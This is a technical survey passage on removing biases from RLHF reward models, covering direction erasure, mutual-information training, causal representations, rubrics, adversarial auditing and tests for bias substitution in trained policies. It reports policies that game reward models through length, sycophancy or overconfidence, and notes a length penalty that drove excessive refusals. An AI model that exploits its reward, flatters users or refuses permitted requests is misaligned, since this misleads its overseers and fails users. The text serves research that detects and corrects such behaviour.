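For reward models, the missing experiment is erasing a signature while holding content fixed. Several language models would rewrite the same right and wrong answers, without markup and at similar lengths, and reviewers would check that the meaning hadn't changed. The direction would be the average difference between the Qwen2.5-7B versions and the others. After removing it, researchers would use new prompts to measure the remaining preference separately for conversation, maths and code, and the margin between right and wrong answers in the same style. If the preference disappeared in every domain and the margin didn't shrink, the signature would be linearly removable. If the preference remained but had opposite signs in different domains, that would support the argument about context. A smaller margin would support the argument about entanglement.

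## Corrections when one direction is not enough

Tests before erasing may show that the bias has several directions, is encoded along a curve, overlaps with quality or depends on context. In those cases, possible remedies range from a slightly larger edit of the reward head to training a new reward model.

### Several directions

HARVE removes several directions from the reward head at once. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,203 pairs, each with a correct and a flawed answer, covering 13 kinds of flaw such as invented court cases or a missing part of a legal test. Before any edit, the eight reward models scored the correct answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Some did far worse on particular flaws. For example, when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the correct answer higher only 21.4% of the time.

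HARVE works as follows:

1. Use the training pairs to find the three or four legal and professional flaws on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each of these flaws, compute the normalized difference of means (flawed minus correct) from only the fooled pairs, in which the flawed answer scores higher.
3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$.
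4. Replace the head $w$ with $w - \alpha\,UU^\top w$, choosing the strength $\alpha$ on separate pairs.

The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer before and after the edit.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted flaws (%) | Other flaws (%) | RM-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
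| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

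Liu and colleagues report an average gain on targeted flaws of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 over the stronger of two fine-tuned versions, but averaging their results for individual models gives 24.0 and 16.6. The fine-tuning was light, with at most 942 pairs and a frozen reward head, so more thorough retraining might do better.

The paper also states that accuracy on other flaws rose in all eight models, but it fell in three of them. Some larger losses do not show in the RM-Bench averages. GRM-Llama-3.2 fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths, and the smallest Skywork model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code.

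All the chosen strengths are above 1 because full removal, at a strength of 1, only brings the flawed answers' average lead to zero. Correct answers need a higher strength to reliably score higher than flawed ones. At 2.5, RM-Mistral penalises these flaws 1.5 times as heavily as it used to reward them.

That makes sense for invented citations, but the directions have an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction for longer, more elaborate answers. A strength above 1 may therefore penalise elaborate style as well. The RM-Bench results can't rule this out because they cover only the Hard split, where the worse answer is always the more elaborate one. RM-Bench also influenced the choice of strengths, so it isn't a fully independent test.

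In an ablation, Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part along elaborate style and a remainder. Removing only the style part changed accuracy on targeted flaws by −0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder by +5.3, and removing the whole directions by +16.7. They conclude that hacking arises from directions that interact. But with a linear head and equal strengths, the two partial edits' reductions in the flawed answers' average lead add up exactly to the full edit's reduction. The apparent interaction arises because accuracy counts only which answer scores higher. If a flawed answer leads by 1 point, with 0.4 from style and 0.6 from the remainder, removing either part alone leaves it ahead, while removing both at a strength just above 1 puts it behind.

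The ablation also doesn't show how many directions are necessary. Unrelated flaws would probably need several directions in total, even if each flaw had only one. Comparing ablation of the full span with ablation of a single direction averaged over all the flaws would be more informative.

Each direction comes from nine fooled pairs on average, and four of the 31 directions come from only three. If unrelated differences were five times as long as the shared shift, nine pairs would give a cosine of only about 0.51 with the true direction. The edits still worked on new pairs, perhaps because the rewrites changed little besides the flaw.

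### Nonlinear dependence

DIR, the training method that Li and colleagues tested on bold text and lists, penalises any statistical dependence on a labelled attribute $b$. It uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. The objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\, \text{prompt and responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b).$$

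Maximising a lower bound on the first term amounts to minimising the usual comparison loss. For the second term, the method relies on the fact that a preference computed from hidden states can't contain more information about $b$ than the hidden states do. It therefore penalises an estimate of the information in the hidden states. A small network $q$ guesses $b_i$ from the difference $\Delta h_i$ between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

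$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The penalty is large when the network assigns higher probability to a pair's own label than to labels from other pairs. Training alternates between the network, which learns to guess $b$, and the reward model, which learns to rank responses while making $b$ harder to guess. If the network guesses poorly, the penalty can miss remaining information about $b$.

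For length, $b$ records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Two yes/no variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated, so the second term of the objective captures only what a correlation would. The penalty on hidden states is stricter, but a preference for medium-length answers could remain. Medium answers are longer than the short answers they beat but shorter than the long ones, so if lengths are spread evenly around the preferred length, knowing which response is longer doesn't help predict which is closer to that length. Labels for several length groups would cover this case.

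On RM-Bench, DIR lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. A Llama policy trained with the corrected reward model still wrote shorter answers than its starting model, with an average of 679 tokens compared with 754, and won 54.3% of comparisons against it. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased Hard accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% and lowered Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 74.9%. This removed most of the style effect, but accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply.

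To study sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some training responses, then tested the models with this phrase added to the worse answers. When 70% of the added phrases were in chosen responses, DIR's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than an ordinary reward model's, averaged over three rates of contamination. When the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses, leaving no bias to learn, DIR's advantage was 5.1 points. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from a general benefit of the training method rather than from removing sycophancy.

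DIR improved results on the sycophancy test less when it targeted length as well as sycophancy. With phrases in 40% of the training data, the gain was 1.8 points, compared with 6.0 when DIR targeted only sycophancy. In the earlier formatting test, a method that penalises only linear correlation did about as well as DIR. None of these experiments shows a bias that only a nonlinear method could remove.

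### Entanglement

If a bias shares its direction with quality, a reward model needs some other information to tell them apart. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to learn the separation without labelling any bias. Their method, CausalRM, maps the final hidden state $h$ to a "causal" vector $z_c$ with 128 entries and a "non-causal" vector $z_n$ with 512. The reward depends only on $z_c$. The model minimises

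$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z_c) + \lambda_1 K(z_c) + \lambda_2 K(z_n) + \lambda_3 \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z_n).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the comparison loss, $K$ penalises the information each vector carries, and $\hat h$ is a reconstruction of $h$ from both vectors. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second head that predicts preferences from $z_n$. The head is trained to lower this loss and the rest of the model to raise it, which removes information about preferences from $z_n$.

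Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. On test responses with the phrase added at random, an ordinary reward model scored 11.4 points lower than one trained and tested on clean data. CausalRM lost 1.7 points. On maths, CausalRM's average score also varied less across length groups (standard deviation 0.03) than that of ODIN (0.12), which uses length explicitly in training.

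But the loss has no term that identifies the phrase as spurious. If the phrases were added independently, the response with the phrase was the chosen one in 94% of the training pairs where only one response had it. The phrase therefore predicts preference very well, so the loss should encourage $z_c$ to keep it. The limits on information probably explain more of the result. Removing them lowered test accuracy from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the second head lowered it by only 3.3 points.

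In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that bias-free factors can be separated from the rest under certain conditions. They assume that underlying factors generate each text, and call a factor bias-free if it is independent of a recorded attribute such as length. The bias-free factors can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, if the text determines all the factors and the remaining factors vary enough with the attribute.

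A second theorem covers unrecorded biases but requires labellers with different tastes. Every labeller must care about all the bias-free factors, and no spurious factor can influence all the labellers. Ng and colleagues point out that a spurious factor shared by all labellers can't be distinguished from a genuine one. CausalRM has the same problem because its data don't identify separate labellers.

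Their practical method, CARD, trains an autoencoder on text, with a penalty for dependence between the bias-free factors and the attribute. It then trains a reward model on those factors alone. In tests with small models and varying amounts of sycophantic wording, CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. But CARD avoids entanglement by definition, because it treats only factors independent of the attribute as bias-free. If longer answers contain more information, CARD discards that information along with the bias because it depends on length.

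Rubrics offer a more direct way to separate a bias from quality. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum

$$r = \sum_j \beta_j s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the score for behaviour $j$. They fitted the weights $\beta_j$ to rankings made by language models instructed to follow the constitution. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, even though the constitution discourages it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy made policies less likely to rate the same poem or argument differently depending on whether the user said they liked it.

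The sycophancy score separates agreement caused by the user's opinion from agreement that would have occurred anyway, which a direction for general agreement mixes together. The scoring model compares a response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Scoring errors still left policies somewhat sensitive to the user's opinion, even with strong penalties.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted weights with sign constraints, requiring $\beta_j \ge 0$ for desirable behaviours and $\beta_j \le 0$ for undesirable ones. This rules out a positive weight on sycophancy, but flattery could still increase the reward through a correlated behaviour such as warmth. The constraints made little difference in the experiments. When the training labels favoured gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, while rubric rewards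 largely did not, with or without constraints. The rubric had no item for which gender a recommendation favoured, so the fitted weights could capture little of the stereotype.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the "auditor", to recognise exploits. A "hacker" policy learns to earn high scores, while the auditor learns from the reward model's activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. They then train a new policy on the reward $r\,A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ controls how strongly a low $A$ reduces the reward.

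With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the auditor raised it only to 36.4%. Helpfulness was nearly the same, at 79.2 and 78.6 respectively. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's outputs gave a sycophancy rate of 43.1%, so the auditor's benefit did not come from the new data alone. A hacker trained only to cheat on coding tasks also became more sycophantic, and an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress others. The exploits may therefore share features in the reward model's hidden states.

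The method has two weaknesses. First, to train the auditor, it selects as exploits responses that score higher than the preferred answer and differ from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. If the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one, an even longer exploit may lie in the same direction and escape selection. Second, multiplying the reward by $A^\gamma$ assumes that scores are positive. If an exploit scores −4 and $A^\gamma = 0.1$, its reward rises to −0.4. Reward models define scores only up to an additive constant, so one should shift them above zero first.

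### Dependence on context

Some biases need correcting only in certain contexts. AllenAI's reward model, for example, penalised hedging indiscriminately on maths questions but had mostly desirable preferences on general-knowledge questions. A conditional correction uses a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$r' = w^\top h - \alpha\, g\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

If the gate $g$ depends only on the prompt, every response to that prompt gets the same edited head, and the earlier formulas for the bias gap and the quality margin still apply. A gate that depends on the response is riskier. Suppose the correction adds 2 points once an answer's hedging passes a threshold. A policy can then learn to gain those points by hedging slightly more. Ji and colleagues also applied a conditional uncertainty correction to language models.

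In the earlier two-dimensional example, the bias shift was (0, 3) in one context and (3, 0) in the other, and removing the average direction failed. A gate can instead remove (0, 1) only in the first context, which eliminates the bias there and keeps the full quality margin. In the second context, the bias is parallel to quality, so removing it would reduce the quality margin to zero. A gate can leave that context unchanged, but correcting its bias requires information from another source.

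Building such a gate requires contrast pairs from each context and a classifier that recognises the context from the prompt. If the classifier misses a maths prompt, the bias remains, and if it mistakes a general-knowledge prompt for maths, the correction can damage a useful preference.

### When a partial linear fix is better

The table compares what each remedy needs and assumes.

| Remedy | Data | Compute | Main assumption |
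|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | 157 pairs for the directions and 79 for the strength | One pass over the pairs, with no extra cost when scoring | The head is linear, and the pairs cover the failures that matter |
| DIR | About 80,000 comparisons for length, with a bias label for each | 67 minutes on eight GPUs, against 50 for ordinary training | Someone can name and label the bias |
| CausalRM | Ordinary comparisons | 4 to 6.5 hours on eight GPUs | Limiting information removes bias before quality |
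| CARD | Comparisons with the biased attribute recorded | Training an autoencoder and a new reward model | Quality is independent of the bias |
| Rubric rewards | A detailed rubric and rankings to fit the weights | Up to 89 language-model judgements per response, plus new responses for sycophancy | The rubric covers the behaviour and the scores are accurate |
| Reward auditing | Comparisons with verified good answers | Reinforcement learning for the hacker as well as the policy | The hacker finds the exploits that a policy would use |
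| Gated removal | Contrast pairs from each context | A small classifier | The prompt reveals the context |

One can check whether a linear fix is enough before paying for these methods. Let $b$ be the bias gap, $q$ the quality margin and $c$ the quality margin lost at full removal. If $b$ is larger than $q$, the bias can outweigh quality. Removal at strength $\alpha$ lets the better answer win on average, whether or not it has the biased feature, when

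$$\frac{b-q}{b-c} < \alpha < \frac{b+q}{b+c}.$$

A suitable $\alpha$ exists exactly when $c$ is smaller than $q$, so even an entangled bias may have a workable linear fix. In the earlier example with $b = 10$, $q = 2$ and $c = 1.2$, $\alpha$ must be between 0.91 and 1.07. If the bias gap $b$ were 3, the range would be 0.56 to 1.19, and a partial removal with $\alpha = 0.7$ would be enough. Partial removal would also keep more of the quality margin than full removal, which matters when scores vary from pair to pair.

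It makes sense to compute this range separately for each important context. If the ranges overlap, a single linear edit at a strength in the overlap takes less work than retraining and is easier to reverse. If each context has a range but the ranges don't overlap, a gate can apply a different strength in each context. Retraining or a rubric is worth the extra work when $c$ is close to or above $q$ in a context that matters, provided the bias can be distinguished from quality in that context using the new data or scores.

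## Checking the correction under selection and training

Every test so far has scored texts chosen in advance. A policy optimised against the corrected reward writes its own texts and shifts towards whatever that reward still scores highly, so a correction that passes on a fixed test set can still produce a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe one such failure, reward bias substitution, in which the policy stops exploiting the corrected bias and starts exploiting another.

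### Corrected on one distribution, exploited on another

Erasing a direction $p$ from a linear head at full strength leaves $w'^\top p = 0$, so moving along $p$ doesn't change the score on any text. But the policy may produce the feature in a way that the contrast pairs didn't cover. Suppose the head is (2, 1), and pairs that padded answers with extra steps gave the direction (1, 0). The edited head is (0, 1). If the policy learns to pad by restating the question, and this shifts the hidden state by (1, 2), the padding still raises the score by 2, and the length bias returns through a direction the pairs missed.

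Erasing one feature can also change the reward for another. Hedging makes an answer longer, so in a reward model that favours length, a hedge might lose 1.5 points for expressing doubt and gain 0.5 for the extra words. Removing the length direction cancels the gain, so the net penalty for hedging grows from 1 point to 1.5. The earlier formula for the gap a pair loses predicts this increase from stored hidden states.

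Removing one bias from the reward can increase the training pressure towards another feature, even if the reward for that feature stays the same. Suppose a policy's longer answers tend to hedge more. A bonus for length then also encourages hedging, which counteracts any bonus for confidence. Once the length bonus is removed, the confidence bonus has a stronger effect and the policy sounds surer. This effect depends on which features occur together in the policy's own answers, so scoring other texts may not reveal it.

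### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies that start from the same model and have the same drift penalty. One is optimal for the original reward and the other for the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether the policies differ in true quality and whether they differ in the average level of any untargeted spurious feature.

| Outcome | True quality | Untargeted biases |
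|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

The definition of substitution covers decreases as well as increases, which the name doesn't suggest. For example, a length correction that left quality unchanged and made the policy less sycophantic would count as substitution. The direction of each change is therefore worth reporting along with the label.

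The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average level of the targeted feature in those data, and the outcome changed from a harmful substitution to a success with side effects.

### What a fixed test set can't show

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no metric computed on a fixed test set can reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection. They constructed four cases with the same test set, reward model and correction, and varied only the starting policy. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with side effects in the second, causes substitution in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. Any metric computed from the test set, such as accuracy, win rate or the correlation between score and length, is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every test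 answer.

The proof describes each answer by its length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length. In the test set the three are independent. In the starting policy's answers they follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a reward with weights $v$, the formula for the optimal policy then gives the new averages

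$$\Sigma v/\beta.$$

The weights are (1, 1, 1) before the correction and (0, 1, 1) after it. Rewarding length also moves every feature that correlates with it. The table uses $\beta = 1$, a standard deviation of 1 for each feature, and no correlation between confidence and quality. The correlations differ slightly from those in the published proof, so that confidence rises in the middle two cases instead of falling.

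| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Success with side effects | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 |

All four corrected policies end with the same average confidence and quality, but the policies that the original reward would have produced differ. Testing only the corrected policy would therefore also miss this difference, so a comparison has to include both policies.

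Test scores can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which the rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the performance of the resulting policies was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. The choice of prompts seems to matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the performance of the trained policies, and recommends testing reward models on prompts close to those used in training.

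If the test answers come from the starting policy, one can weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimal policy would write. This works poorly when optimisation favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives. With $\beta = 0.02$, an answer whose reward is 1 point higher than another's gets $e^{50}$ times the weight, so the estimate would usually depend on a single answer per prompt.

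A matching theorem shows that it is enough to measure true quality and the average level of every untargeted spurious feature under both optimised policies. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of spurious features. An experiment can therefore at most support the claim that no substitution occurred among the features it measured, and averages can still hide changes that cancel out.

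### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general instructions with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from its score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value, and ran each for 600 steps.

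They then tested the policies on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on TriviaQA, where the policy answers in its own words and states how likely its answer is to be right. The AUC measures how well this stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last row gives the share of right answers that the policy changed to wrong ones after the user objected.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
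|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At the strongest penalty, the policy's TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and its confidence in its answers rose slightly. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

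Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and only 0.04 of that increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lost accuracy. They didn't test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding more confident, or whether it refused more questions. The result also fits an overcorrection in which confidence rose as a minor side effect.

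The run provides limited evidence about linear erasure because the penalty acted on tokens instead of erasing a direction. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little bias to remove. The strongest penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training, so it rewarded brevity. Erasure at full strength removes the reward for moving along the length direction without rewarding movement the other way, so it should push the policy less. Erasure at a strength above 1 would act more like the penalty.

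Erasing a direction also deletes any quality signal along it, while a token penalty leaves the reward model's own scores unchanged. With either method, changing the reward for one feature can change other features correlated with it, and checking only the target feature and one accuracy test can miss the damage. Fein and colleagues tested their erased directions under best-of-N selection but didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards, so the size of these side effects for an erased direction is unknown.

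### Evidence from published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, and none had enough evidence to show that it worked without side effects. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or in a later test. The papers on twelve others reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of untargeted biases. The papers on the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. Most of the methods lack the measurements needed to judge them, so the survey doesn't show that they failed.

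When Papadatos and Freedman selected from more candidates with one reward model, the chosen answers became more sycophantic. Their linear probe penalty reversed this trend, but they didn't measure the quality of the chosen answers, so we can't tell whether the penalty succeeded or overcorrected.

Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated Fein and colleagues' length correction under best-of-64 selection. They count it among the five because it failed on AllenAI's model, although it kept a gain on the other four. Huang and colleagues' calibration gained on two models and lost on two. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so it is unclear whether the linear probe's gains came with side effects. All the candidates came from one small Llama model, and the two papers share several authors, so an independent test with another starting policy would be useful.

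Penalising length might encourage other faults. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a similar length penalty still declined in quality late in training, apparently because it refused too many requests. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour endorsement, but this is only a correlation, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts showed no reliable link with length.

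### Has the bias returned or moved?

If a policy still gets worse after the correction, the remedy depends on whether the original bias has returned through a direction the erasure missed or optimisation is now exploiting another feature. The average level of each feature isn't enough to tell which has happened. For example, a policy's answers may get longer because the corrected reward model still rewards length, or because it rewards including examples, which make answers longer.

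The developer can distinguish between these explanations by making new contrast pairs from the policy's own answers. To test for length, the developer can pad some answers without adding information and compare the corrected reward model's scores. To test for confidence, the developer can replace hedges with neutral words so that the length stays the same. The table assumes that the developer has corrected length and compares the policy with its starting model.

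| Change in the policy's answers | Score on the new pairs | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Padding raises it | Length bias has returned through a missed direction | Estimate a direction from the new pairs and remove it together with the old one |
| Longer | Padding has no effect | Another rewarded feature brings length with it | Find that feature and test whether its reward is deserved |
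| No longer, but surer | Removing hedges raises it | The pressure has moved to confidence | Correct confidence as well, then repeat the test |
| No longer, but surer | Removing hedges has no effect | Confidence comes with another feature, or the change is noise | Run more seeds and test other features |

If the pressure has moved to confidence, scoring the new hedging pairs with the original reward model also helps. If the original model's bonus for confidence was smaller, the erasure increased the bonus, probably because the length direction included some hedging. Rebuilding that direction from pairs with equal amounts of hedging may then be enough. If the bonus is the same in both models, erasing the length direction didn't cause it, and confidence needs its own correction.

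### A protocol

The following procedure adapts the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues to an erased direction:

1. Choose the measurements in advance. Track at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and refusals too. Measure accuracy on free-text questions with known answers as well as on multiple-choice ones. For open-ended prompts, use a judge that is independent of the reward model.
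2. Choose two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Use prompts like those planned for training.
3. Sample many answers to each prompt, for instance 64, and select the best with the original reward model and again with the corrected one. Compare the two sets of selected answers on every measure. The same samples can serve for every removal strength.
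4. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, and rescale the corrected scores to match.
5. If selection reveals no harm, run a short training run with each reward, using several seeds. Best-of-N can choose only among answers that the starting policy already gives, while training can find new ways to exploit the reward.
6. If quality falls, repeat the test at strengths $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a partial removal gives a better policy than no removal, full removal went too far. If no strength helps, the direction probably carries quality information, and a different eraser or better pairs are necessary.
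7. Estimate the direction again from a different source of data, such as human instead of model judgements, and check whether the outcome is the same.

Selection can imitate training more closely by picking an answer with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of picked answers approaches that of the optimal policy with drift penalty $\beta$.

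The spread of the scores can matter more than their accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave good and bad answers similar scores. A policy trained on it did worse than policies trained on less accurate reward models. Removing a bias can increase the spread. In an example by Lamparth and colleagues, the bias partly cancelled the other features, and removing it raised the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41. Some training methods also rescale rewards in every batch, so the spread is worth recording during training too.

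Several seeds are necessary because results vary widely between training runs. In the length-penalty experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty ran from 0.29 to 0.52. Testing on only 1,000 questions explains about ±3 percentage points of uncertainty, so most of the interval comes from differences between seeds. A single run could have shown almost no harm or a fall twice as large as the average. For the same reason, a finding of no effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected a change large enough to matter.
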